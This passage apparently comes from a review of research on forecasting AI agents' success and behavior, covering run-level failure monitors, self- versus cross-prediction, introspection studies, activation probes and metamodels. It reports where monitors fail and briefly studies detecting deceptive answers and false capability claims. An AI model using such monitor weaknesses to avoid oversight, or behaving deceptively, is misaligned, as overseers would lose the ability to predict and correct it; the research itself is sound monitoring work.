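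In the SWE-agent data, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, among the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns. In the SWE-rebench runs, which came from a stronger model, it stayed at chance through twenty turns. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) added runs from three more combinations of model and agent software to the SWE-rebench runs, for a total of 147,002. Within-task AUROC was about 0.50 after 20,000 tokens in all four combinations. On the SWE-rebench runs it reached 0.56 after 60,000 tokens, but only 23 percent of runs were still going by then.

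Weaker agents' failures were easier to predict. After ten turns, within-task AUROC was 0.636 for the smallest Llama model and 0.569 for the largest. Across the 17 LiveClawBench models, AUROC fell as ability rose, from 0.832 for the weakest to 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Each of these models ran each task three times, so a task it both passed and failed gives only two pairs of a successful and a failed run. The scores for individual models are therefore noisy, with about 60 pairs per model on average, and chance would typically move a score by about 0.08. The overall trend is better evidence than any one model's score, but it doesn't establish that ability is the cause.

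### Choosing tasks or stopping runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then tested which kind of prediction saves more computing. They replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counted how many different tasks each policy solved. The simplest policy tried the tasks in turn. An allocation policy favored tasks with a high estimated chance of success per token. It took its initial estimates from another model's results and updated them after each attempt. A third policy used the rebuilt automaton to stop unpromising runs after five turns.

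With the Qwen3.6 model and a budget of 2 million tokens, allocation solved 162 of 500 tasks, while trying the tasks in turn solved 53. A policy given each task's true success rate solved 173. On the Laguna runs, stopping runs early solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than allocation, depending on the budget, and did no better than trying tasks in turn. Adding early stopping to allocation reduced the number of tasks solved by 0.6 to 4.2, which is small enough to be chance.

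The researchers also simulated better monitors to find when early stopping would help. On the Laguna runs, adding early stopping to allocation helped only once the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. The real early monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55. On the SWE-rebench runs, even a perfect monitor didn't help with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens. Early stopping probably needs such an accurate monitor because allocation already chooses tasks the agent is likely to solve, so there are few failures to catch and every false alarm stops a run that would likely have succeeded.

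This comparison favors allocation because every solved task counts equally, so the policy can skip hard ones. A company that needs a particular bug fixed can't replace it with an easier one. The allocation policies also relied on the average number of tokens each task took, which the researchers calculated from the recorded runs and which wouldn't be available for a new task. Starting with estimates from a different setting can reduce the number of tasks solved. On the SWE-rebench runs, a policy that started from the SWE-agent results solved 46 tasks, compared with 53 for one that started with no information.

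Stopping a run is more attractive if a new attempt is likely to succeed, which depends on why the run was failing. Shi and Assunção (2026) distinguish the three causes in their title, *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, and argue that only a bad run calls for another attempt by the same model. In the Django example, the failure-rate predictor would flag runs on the hard task, where a retry succeeds one time in ten, and miss the failure on the easy task, where a retry succeeds nine times in ten.

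Acting on a monitor's alarms can lower an agent's success rate even when the monitor is accurate. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, calculate that restarting the runs flagged by a monitor with 90 percent accuracy can lower the success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35, depending on how often the new runs succeed. Suppose 50 of 100 runs would succeed, and the monitor stops 45 of the failing runs and 5 of the successful ones. If none of the 50 replacements succeed, the number of successes falls to 45. If 80 percent of them succeed, it rises to 85. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, report an actual case in which acting on a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 cut one model's success rate by 26 percentage points.

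*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is the most successful counterexample, and its monitor waits longer before stopping a run. The monitor was trained partly on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task, and it could raise no alarms in the first 20 steps. With a target of stopping no more than 5 percent of successful runs, it saved 15 to 20 percent of tokens. With a looser target, restarting stopped runs from scratch raised one model's success rate only from 66.6 to 66.8 percent. Making the stopped run's code edits available to the new run raised it to 71.8 percent, so most of the gain came from keeping earlier work.

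### Beyond coding agents

Pooling test cases with different base rates affects the AUROC of any predictor, including one that predicts an agent's choices. If most cases have very high or very low rates, a predictor can get a high AUROC just by recognizing the kind of case. Testing whether it does more than that requires repeated runs of the same case.

The pattern also appears outside programming. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined 10,832 runs from tau2-bench, which simulates customer service. Scoring each run by its unit's failure rate would give a pooled AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98, though they tested no run-level monitors on this benchmark. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, studied mathematics problems with 256 recorded answers each. A probe on a small reasoning model's activations after four tokens had an AUROC of 0.849 when answers to different problems were pooled,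 but 0.496, about chance, when comparing answers to the same problem.

Early run-level signals may not be weak everywhere. In a later check, Bulut found strong signals in three of 22 problems, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. In two of the three, the failed answers were much shorter, apparently because the model had skipped its reasoning. Failures that begin with an obvious misstep may therefore be predictable from the start.

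The evidence on recent models is also thin. Shi and Assunção tested runs from seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and again found that task difficulty predicted failure far better (AUROC 0.92) than the run did (about 0.62). But each model tried each task only once, so their data can't show whether a monitor could tell Opus 4.6's failing runs from its successful runs of the same task.

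## Models trained to predict other models

Most of the predictors discussed so far forecast whether a model will succeed. Someone who relies on a model may instead need to know what it will answer or choose. One way to predict this is to train a second language model on the first model's past answers. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) started this line of work with an experiment in *Looking Inward*. They mainly studied *self-prediction*, in which a model forecasts its own behavior, and compared it with *cross-prediction*, in which another model trained on the same data forecasts that behavior.

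### Asking about hypothetical answers

The experiment starts with an ordinary prompt, such as a request to complete the sentence "Near the summits of Mount". The researchers record the target model's answer at temperature zero. In a separate conversation, they quote the prompt and ask what the second character of the target model's response would be. If the answer is "Fuji", the correct forecast is "u". They ask for one character because a model could produce the whole answer just by responding to the quoted prompt. The model must also give its forecast without writing out any reasoning first.

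Other questions asked what the first, second or third word of the answer would be, or whether the answer would start with a vowel. For number sequences, the model had to say whether its answer would be even or odd. For multiple-choice questions, it had to say whether it would pick one of two named options, and for dilemmas about money, whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option.

Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 of these questions with the correct forecasts. The training prompts came from six datasets, including Wikipedia sentences, lists of countries and school science questions. The test prompts came from six others, including story sentences, lists of animals and harder academic questions. Both sets covered the same properties, so the models were never tested on a new kind of question. For example, a model trained to predict the second character of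 a country's name had to do the same for an animal's name.

Training raised GPT-4o's average accuracy in predicting itself from 32.6 to 49.4 percent. An even-or-odd question has two possible answers and a question about the first word has thousands, so accuracy should be compared with a baseline that always names the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues count any forecast that doesn't beat this baseline as a failure. Models without this training scored about the same as the baseline. After training, GPT-4o beat it on some properties but not on others, such as the third word of its answer.

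### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the answers of Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, using the same examples that Llama had received about itself. They also did the reverse. These are the accuracies on the held-out datasets:

| Target model | Predicting itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

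Each model predicted itself better than the other model did. If the training examples were the only useful information, the more capable model should have predicted both targets better. Binder and colleagues conclude that the models have *privileged access*, meaning information about themselves that another model trained on the same examples lacks. GPT-4 showed a similar advantage, but the weaker GPT-3.5's was only 0.8 percentage points.

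A shortage of examples doesn't seem to explain the gap, because in a separate analysis GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2 percent after about 10,000 examples. The gap is also unlikely to come from facts the models had already memorized about themselves, because they predicted themselves poorly before the fine-tuning.

The paper suggests that the models may use *self-simulation*. Llama would first work out internally that it would answer "Fuji", then extract the "u" later in the same computation. GPT-4o can learn patterns in Llama's answers, but it has no copy of Llama to run.

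The models' calibration fits this explanation. Binder and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of 1,000 prompts at temperature 1 and compared their distribution with the model's forecasts. If a model names "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent, it should predict "a" as the second character 70 percent of the time. For Llama's lists of animals, self-prediction training cut the average gap between forecast and actual frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while cross-prediction training only cut it to 21.3. The training data contained only the answer at temperature zero, so the models couldn't have learned these frequencies from it. Llama had no clear advantage on multiple-choice options or dilemmas.

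### When the target's behavior changes

In another test, the researchers took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions. This also changed how GPT-4o answered other prompts. Where its answers had changed, GPT-4o's forecasts matched the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent.

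The forecasts therefore followed the change only loosely. At least 43 percent of them matched neither the old nor the new behavior, and the model lost its ability to predict itself when given larger amounts of the further training. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found a similar limit for models trained to explain their own answers. Explanations followed a model's changing behavior when at least 70 percent of the training labels agreed with its current behavior. At 60 percent or below, the explanations became inaccurate for both the old and new behavior.

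An outside predictor has no comparable way to update itself. If the shop's supplier retrains the refund agent, a predictor trained on last month's decisions will keep predicting what the old agent would do until someone retrains it on new decisions.

### Where the advantage disappears

Binder and colleagues found that models couldn't beat the baseline when predicting properties of their own longer answers, such as the main character's name in a story, the length of an answer, or whether a movie review would be positive. This would make sense if models predict their behavior by simulating themselves, since a model can't work through a 500-word story internally before producing its first token. The training also gave no consistent improvement on broader tests of self-knowledge, except on a token-prediction task that closely resembled the training.

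The advantage also disappeared on a question of more practical interest, whether Llama would change its answer if a user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this with 74.5 percent accuracy and GPT-4o with 76.5 percent, against a baseline of 50 percent. This result gives no evidence of introspection, but it is encouraging for cross-prediction, because an outside model learned to predict the target's response to pressure as well as the target itself did.

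### Similarity as a rival explanation

A model might predict its own behavior better than another model can because it has special access to itself, or because the other model is less similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o can't separate these explanations, because the two models differ in training data and design. A stricter test would compare a model's predictions of itself with a near-identical model's predictions of it.

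Their own experiment used 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random seed used to train them. The researchers first measured how much more probability each model gave to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical version of it. They then asked the model which sentence was better English. If a model has privileged access, its stated judgments should match its own probabilities better than those of a near-identical model.

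A model's judgments correlated about as closely with the probabilities of closely related models as with its own. The correlation was significantly lower only for unrelated models, by about 0.03. Even within one model, it never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on which word should come next in a passage, also found no extra effect when the judgments and probabilities came from the same model.

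This doesn't contradict the result in *Looking Inward*, because Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning, and Binder and colleagues' models were also poor at predicting themselves before training. It does show which control the earlier experiment lacked. In that experiment, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting GPT-4 leveled off at about 36.2 percent, only one point higher than for Llama, even though OpenAI made both GPT models. This is only weak evidence against similarity as the full explanation, because models from the same company can still answer differently, and these two were not near-copies of each other.

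Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, report stronger evidence for privileged access. They fine-tuned several models to describe what patterns in Llama 3.1 8B's activations represent, such as the names of cities. In the table, the first score measures agreement with existing descriptions, and the second measures how well the explanations predict where a pattern will be active in new text. Both are out of 100:

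| Model explaining Llama 3.1 8B | Agreement with descriptions | Prediction of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Llama 3.1 8B explained its own activations better than the much larger Llama 70B explained them, so capability was not decisive. But the earlier version of Llama 3.1 8B did just as well. Differences in how models encode information also mattered. The researchers trained a conversion between the two models' activations before obtaining Llama 70B's scores in the table. When they started with an untrained conversion, its scores were only 63.9 and 12.6. These results fit an advantage shared by a family of similar models. They concern descriptions of activations, not behavior.

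### Reports that an outsider could also make

Some apparent self-knowledge requires no access to the model. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature setting was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting was. Their judgments were no more accurate than those of other models reading the same sentence, and neither group did better than chance.

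The researchers propose that a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation. Temperature is an especially hard test because the software applies it after the network has computed its scores, so the network can only infer the setting from the tokens already drawn. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can predict its next answer.

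*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input text's initial embeddings matched or beat the models' predictions. When the researchers removed the connection between the labels and the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always naming the most common label. The models had probably been classifying the text, which any outside reader could do.

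Singh and colleagues add a second requirement for introspection. A model must not only use its internal states but also represent facts about them, such as that it guessed an answer. They accept that the results in *Looking Inward* could reflect privileged access, but point out that self-simulation wouldn't meet this requirement, since running a computation is different from representing facts about it.

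*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named concepts artificially added to their activations about 20 percent of the time. Singh and colleagues found that four open models often reported such tampering when only the prompt was unusual, so those models may have been detecting only that something was odd. Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat the test on the Claude models. This dispute matters little for forecasting behavior, because a model that accurately simulates its next answer is a useful predictor whether or not it represents facts about its own states.

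### Two models trained on the same experiments

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested cross-prediction on more natural behavior. Its automated system runs a target model many times on real user prompts, looks for unexpected behavior, and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the error to one response in 30.

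Each experiment supplies a yes-or-no question about whether a particular edit would change the behavior. The answer is yes if the edit changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was 15 points or less. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 questions about Qwen's behavior, and fresh copies of both on the same number about Llama's. They tested each predictor on well over a thousand new questions about its target. For both targets, the other model predicted the target's behavior as well as the target did.

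Of these studies, this one comes closest to directly repeating the comparison in *Looking Inward*, and it found no privileged access. Unlike in *Looking Inward*, both predictors could read the target's actual response to the original prompt, which gives an outsider much of the information that a model would otherwise have to get by simulating itself. Li and colleagues did find a self-prediction advantage with the same pair of models, but on the narrower question of whether removing a hint would change an answer. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that models need more training on varied questions before any private information helps.

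*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) also found no consistent advantage for self-prediction. After training, a stronger Qwen model could predict Llama's behavior better than Llama could. But in a comparison of Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, each did better on itself when estimating how often an edit would change its answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) supports privileged access in a different way, because models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behavior more than other models' explanations did.

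The evidence suggests that, after fine-tuning, a model can predict some short, simple properties of its own behavior better than other models can. It doesn't show that the model would still have this advantage over a near-identical model, or that the advantage extends to the behavior people most want to forecast.

### How well an outside model can predict

Tests of introspection look at the gap between self-prediction and cross-prediction accuracy, but an outside predictor's usefulness depends on cross-prediction accuracy alone. If both scores are 95 percent, the target model shows no privileged access to its own behavior but is very easy to predict. If a model predicts itself with 50 percent accuracy and another model predicts it with 30 percent accuracy, the gap is large, but neither predictor may be accurate enough to use.

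The cross-prediction score depends partly on how similarly the two models behave. Suppose the shop's refund agent and another model make the same decision on 85 percent of requests. The other model can then predict the agent with 85 percent accuracy by deciding each request itself, without learning anything about the agent. Training on the agent's record only has to correct the remaining 15 percent. An exact copy of the agent could predict every decision, except where decisions vary between runs.

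The kind of data also matters, sometimes more than the amount. GPT-4o gained little from examples of Llama's answers beyond the first 10,000. In Karvonen and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 had no training on Gemma's behavior but predicted the effects of edits with an AUROC of 0.814 after reading Gemma's original response. GPT-5.5 reached 0.819. Those scores may overstate how well the method works on arbitrary edits, because the study excluded effects between 15 and 50 percentage points and cases without a clear cause.

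*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested how well models could predict how often they would show various behaviors when given different kinds of information. When the models had only an abstract description of a behavior, the correlation between their forecasts and their measured behavior was 0.04. It rose to 0.19 with a record of their past behavior and to 0.24 with the exact test questions. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, used the same record to predict the models' behavior better than they did themselves, though its correlation of 0.28 was still weak.

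The score can depend more on the property being predicted than on the predictor. GPT-4o predicted Llama's response to "Are you sure?" with 76.5 percent accuracy but averaged 31.8 percent on the other properties, such as characters and words. Part of that difference arises because some properties have more possible answers than others.

Models can't always predict how a prompt edit will affect their own answers. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, adding a short misleading statement changed the answer to a simple arithmetic problem from 623 to 622 in nine of ten GPT-5.5 runs and all ten Gemini 3.1 Pro runs, though both models had predicted that their answers wouldn't change. In this case, GPT-5.5's actual behavior would have correctly predicted Gemini's.

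For any property, a cross-prediction score is only a lower bound on how predictable the target is, because another predictor might do better. GPT-4o scored 31.8 percent when predicting Llama's answers, for example, but Llama scored 48.5 percent when predicting its own answers to the same questions. At temperature zero, running a copy of Llama under the same conditions would have predicted almost every answer correctly. The bound applies only to the prompts and properties in the test, and a small test adds statistical error. A high score on a representative test is therefore good evidence that an outsider can forecast the target. A low score may only mean that the predictor was too different from the target or had the wrong information.

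## Reading success and behavior from internal activations

Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can give a predictor the model's activations as well as text. Llama 3.1 8B passes each token through 32 *layers*, and each layer turns the previous layer's output into a new list of 4,096 numbers. At the last token of the prompt, these lists can reflect the whole prompt, before the model has generated any of its answer.

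A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a property, such as upcoming success, from one of these lists. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. Researchers keep probes simple so that their predictions rely mostly on what the target model has already computed. A large network trained on activations might instead learn to judge the difficulty of questions by itself, which a weighted sum has little capacity to do.

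### A direction for success

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest linear probes. They gave a model questions with known answers and recorded one layer's activations at the end of each question. They then averaged the activations for the questions it went on to answer correctly, and separately for those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages is a direction, *w*. A new question's score is how far its activations, *h*, lie along that direction:

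score = (h − m) · w / |w|,

where *m* is the point halfway between the averages, the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products, and |w| is the length of *w*.

Suppose each list has only two numbers, and the averages are (5, 6) for right answers and (2, 2) for wrong ones. Then *w* is (3, 4), its length is 5 and *m* is (3.5, 4). A question with activations (4.5, 5) scores (1 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 1.4, which puts it on the side of the right answers. One with activations (3, 3) scores −1.1. These scores aren't probabilities, but AUROC depends only on their order.

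According to Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues had already tested a similar probe on Anthropic's models in 2022. Kadavath's group also fine-tuned models to estimate their chance of success before answering. This worked fairly well, but less well on new kinds of task. Semantic entropy probes, introduced in 2024, estimate semantic entropy instead of correctness, so training them requires no answer key.

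### From trivia to other questions

*No Answer Needed* covers six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all run at temperature zero. The researchers used 10,000 trivia questions to find the layer in each model that best predicted success. Early layers did poorly, and AUROC leveled off around the middle of the network. The best layer was the 15th of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, but the 77th of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

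They then trained the direction on other trivia questions and tested it on different subjects. For comparison, they trained a text-based assessor on the same trivia and asked each model how confident it was that it could answer. These are the average AUROCs over the six models:

| Test questions | Text assessor | Stated confidence | Direction in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (familiar) | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
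| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The direction was much better than the assessor on unfamiliar subjects, where text-based assessors usually do poorly. On familiar trivia, however, a text-based assessor that used decision trees averaged 0.86, well above the direction's 0.78, though it transferred even less well than the assessor in the table. Stated confidence was occasionally the best signal. On simple arithmetic, it scored 0.913 for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.835 for the direction.

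Learning the direction takes little data. About 160 questions gave solid results, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of more than 48,000. Some models also answered "I don't know" without being invited to, and the questions where they did had especially low scores. The direction therefore carries information about declining to answer as well as about correctness.

On GSM8K, every method performed close to chance. The paper suggests that models represent success at recalling facts and success at mathematical reasoning differently. The prompt may also have contributed, because its three examples gave final answers without intermediate steps. The models solved 11 to 44 percent of the problems. The result therefore applies to word problems that models answer immediately, which is not how people normally use them for mathematics.

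### Mathematics and longer reasoning

Probes trained on mathematics do better. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reads activations from the few fixed tokens that chat software adds after a user's message to mark the start of the model's turn. The researchers chose the layer and the exact token using separate validation questions. They compared the probe with two predictors that use only the text, one based on word counts that give rarer words more weight and the other based only on the question's length.

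For a small Qwen mathematics model under greedy decoding, the probe's average AUROC over three problem sets was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the word-based predictor and 0.61 for the length-based one. The word-based predictor did better on programming problems, with AUROCs of about 0.85 for two Qwen coding models, compared with about 0.90 for the probe.

The paper also reports that probes get worse when a model reasons for longer. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort, the average AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. The results for individual problem sets vary widely:

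| Problem set | Test problems | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |

The reported average covers MATH, GSM8K and AIME. At high effort the model solved 28 of the 30 AIME problems, so the AIME score of 0.375 depends on two failures. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. A small nonlinear network beat the linear probe only on AIME, but this was enough to raise the high-effort average to 0.76, seemingly recovering much of the loss. The AMC results are better evidence of a decline, though there was no decline on MATH.

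The researchers then used the probes to choose a model for each problem. The options were two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at each of its three effort levels, each with its own probe. For every problem, the router picked the option with the highest value of

estimated chance of success − λ × cost,

where a larger λ puts more weight on saving money. On MATH, the router reached 92.1 percent accuracy for $12.56. Using high effort for every problem gave 92.0 percent for $40.00, so the saving was about 70 percent. But medium effort for every problem gave 91.4 percent for $11.78, which is nearly as good without any probes. The router was more useful when accuracy mattered most. With λ at zero it reached 93.1 percent for about $26, better and cheaper than high effort alone.

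### What activations add to the text

The prompt and the model's weights together determine the activations, so someone who has both can calculate everything a probe reads. The probe's advantage is that the model has already done the calculation. The apparent size of that advantage depends on the text-based predictor the probe is compared with.

Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, compared activations with BERT, an older and much smaller language model that reads only the text. They predicted whether Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B would solve mathematics problems by reasoning step by step. Half the answers in each test were correct, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Before the models had written anything, a small neural network reading their activations had these accuracies:

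| Problems | Llama: BERT | Llama: activations | Mistral: BERT | Mistral: activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 53.5% | 60.0% | 60.1% | 64.7% |
| Olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 68.8% | 71.8% |
| Chinese school exercises | 66.2% | 69.1% | 65.5% | 67.1% |

Activations were better in all six comparisons, but by only 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. Each comparison used about 1,000 test problems, so the smallest gaps could be due to chance. The researchers cut off every answer at 512 tokens, and Llama's Olympiad answers averaged about 400. Some failures may therefore be unfinished solutions, in which case the classifier was partly predicting length.

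Waiting to read activations until the model starts answering doesn't necessarily improve predictions much. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) used activations at the first token of the answer to predict whether the answer was correct, with about 75 percent accuracy. For Gemma 2 9B, a classifier using these activations was right on 78.5 percent of trivia questions, compared with 73.5 percent for always guessing "correct".

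Activations help even less when compared with stronger baselines. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), they predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points more accurately than features of the prompt, and did worse in one group of questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that activations added about 0.05 to the AUROC of a baseline that included features of the question. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that once the answer was complete, ten simple features of the visible text matched or beat probes.

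These results mostly concern correctness, which may be unusually hard to read from activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* points out that correctness depends on a relation between the answer and the world, and the model need not represent that relation. By contrast, the model's own computation produces a refusal, so the activations must encode it at some point. The same is true of any choice a model makes, but the information may not be there before the answer starts, and a linear probe may not be able to find it.

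### Own prospects or general difficulty

A probe that predicts success may be detecting how likely this particular model is to succeed, or only how hard the question is for models in general. Difficulty alone can produce high scores. Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was correct from the results of other attempts at the same problem. The AUROC was 0.873, within the 0.79 to 0.95 range of published probes of reasoning models, even though most problems had only one other attempt. Bulut's own probe was near chance at telling apart right and wrong answers to the same problem. It also lost most of its signal across problems as the model wrote, with its AUROC falling to about 0.55 from the 32nd token onward.

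*LLMs Encode Their Failures* compares the two kinds of difficulty using AMC problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes' estimates of difficulty for students correlated with the ratings at 0.83 to 0.87, while their estimates of the model's own success rate correlated with the measured rate at only 0.40 to 0.64. Part of this gap is noise, because the researchers estimated GPT-OSS-20B's success rates from just five runs per problem. The probes trained on a model's results still predicted its failures better than the student ratings did, so these probes picked up information beyond human difficulty.

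A stricter test is to predict one model's success from another model's activations. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Masked by Consensus* with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly, using activations from either the target or another model processing the same question. The other models' activations worked as well as the target's own on mathematics, and on factual questions for two of the three targets.

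That could happen because the models tend to succeed and fail together. Any two of them had the same result on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematics problems. The researchers therefore also scored the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The target's own activations then had an advantage of about 5 percent on factual questions, but still none on mathematics.

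On the factual questions, the target's activations could predict its success better than another model's do, even without containing private information about the target. This could happen if the other model's activations predict that model's own success, because those predictions are wrong for the target on these questions, where only one of the two models succeeds. The other model's activations would then contain private information about that model, so the result is still evidence that some activations reflect a particular model's knowledge.

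A predictor's general ability can matter more than this private information. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5 72B was better than Llama 3 70B at predicting whether Llama would be correct, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly.

### Forecasting the activations of an answer

In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) forecast the model's activations during its answer instead of training a separate probe for every property. A *metamodel* is a second network that takes activations from the prompt and predicts the average activations over the whole answer. A probe trained on real answers can then be applied to the forecast before the model answers.

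The main target was layer 18 of Qwen3.5-9B. The training data came from 500,000 real chatbot prompts, with four answers to each at temperature 1. Two metamodels, one linear and one a neural network, predict only the average over possible answers. Two others, a bell-curve model and a more flexible "flow" model, also predict how much the answers will vary. The researchers scored the predicted averages with

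R² = 1 − (squared error of the forecast) / (squared error of predicting the overall mean),

so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than making the same forecast for every prompt:

| Test prompts | Linear | Neural network | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | 0.784 | 0.874 | 0.852 |
| WeirdChat (unexpected AI behavior) | 0.610 | 0.731 | 0.729 |
| IFEval (detailed instructions) | 0.500 | 0.684 | 0.671 |

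The metamodels were not trained on WeirdChat or IFEval for these scores. A high R² still doesn't mean that the forecast captures anything a user would care about. Answers to a question about French cooking will share a topic, and probably a language and format, so much of their average activation may be easy to predict. The bell-curve model's estimates of variation are closer to a measure of predictability. On ordinary chats, they correlated at 0.83 with the actual variation in the four answers' activations. The model needed no sampled answers when forecasting, but it overstated the variation by about half.

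He and Jiralerspong then tested whether the forecasts reveal behavior. GPT-6 Luna labeled 10,640 answers to WeirdChat prompts for safety failures, content about self-harm or eating disorders, and deception or false claims about the model's capabilities. For this test, they trained new metamodels with some WeirdChat prompts added to the training data. They compared reading a behavior from the forecast with training a classifier directly on the prompt's activations.

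The main measure was average precision, which is higher when a predictor's highest-ranked cases contain fewer false alarms. A random ranking scores about the base rate. The neural network's forecasts beat the direct classifier on each of the three behaviors and on all target behaviors combined, though some of the gains were small. By AUROC, at least one of the four metamodels beat the direct classifier in every comparison, but this is weaker evidence because any of the four could have done so. The best metamodel differed by behavior, with the linear one best for deception, for example.

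The metamodel's forecast can't contain more information than the prompt activations it comes from. Its advantage probably comes from training, because the metamodel learned from half a million unlabeled prompts, while the direct classifier had only 1,596 labeled ones. That would make metamodels most useful for behaviors that are rare or expensive to label. The test also pools different prompts. Each method gives the same forecast for all four answers to a prompt, so none can predict which answers will be deceptive.

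### Who can read the activations

Probes take little compute once someone has access to a model's activations. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained theirs in under three minutes on an ordinary processor, and using a probe requires only one pass through the prompt. But Afzal and colleagues note that companies that sell proprietary models typically don't provide this access. The developer of a proprietary model can probe it, and anyone can probe an open model, but a shop that rents its refund agent from a commercial provider usually sees only text.

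The shop could instead run an open model on each customer's message and train a probe on that model's activations, using the commercial agent's past results as labels. The experiments in *Masked by Consensus* suggest that this can work when the two models succeed and fail on similar cases. He and Jiralerspong found that metamodels can also use another model's activations. With 100,000 training prompts, activations from the older Qwen2.5-7B predicted Qwen3.5-9B's average answer activations with an R² of 0.806, compared with 0.856 from Qwen3.5-9B's own. For Gemma 4 12B, a model from a different company, the figures were 0.819 and 0.846.

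Training such a metamodel still requires the target's answer activations, so a customer couldn't build one for a closed model. A probe for success needs only a record of right and wrong answers. Neither study tested closed models, and a small open model may not help much in predicting which questions a much stronger one will get wrong.

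## Forecasting from reasoning traces and explanations

A shop that rents its refund agent may be able to read what the agent writes about its decisions, even though it can't read the agent's activations. A reasoning model produces a trace before it answers, and most models will explain an answer on request. After the agent handles a claim, a predictor could use that text to forecast whether the agent would decide the same way again, or how it would decide a slightly different claim.

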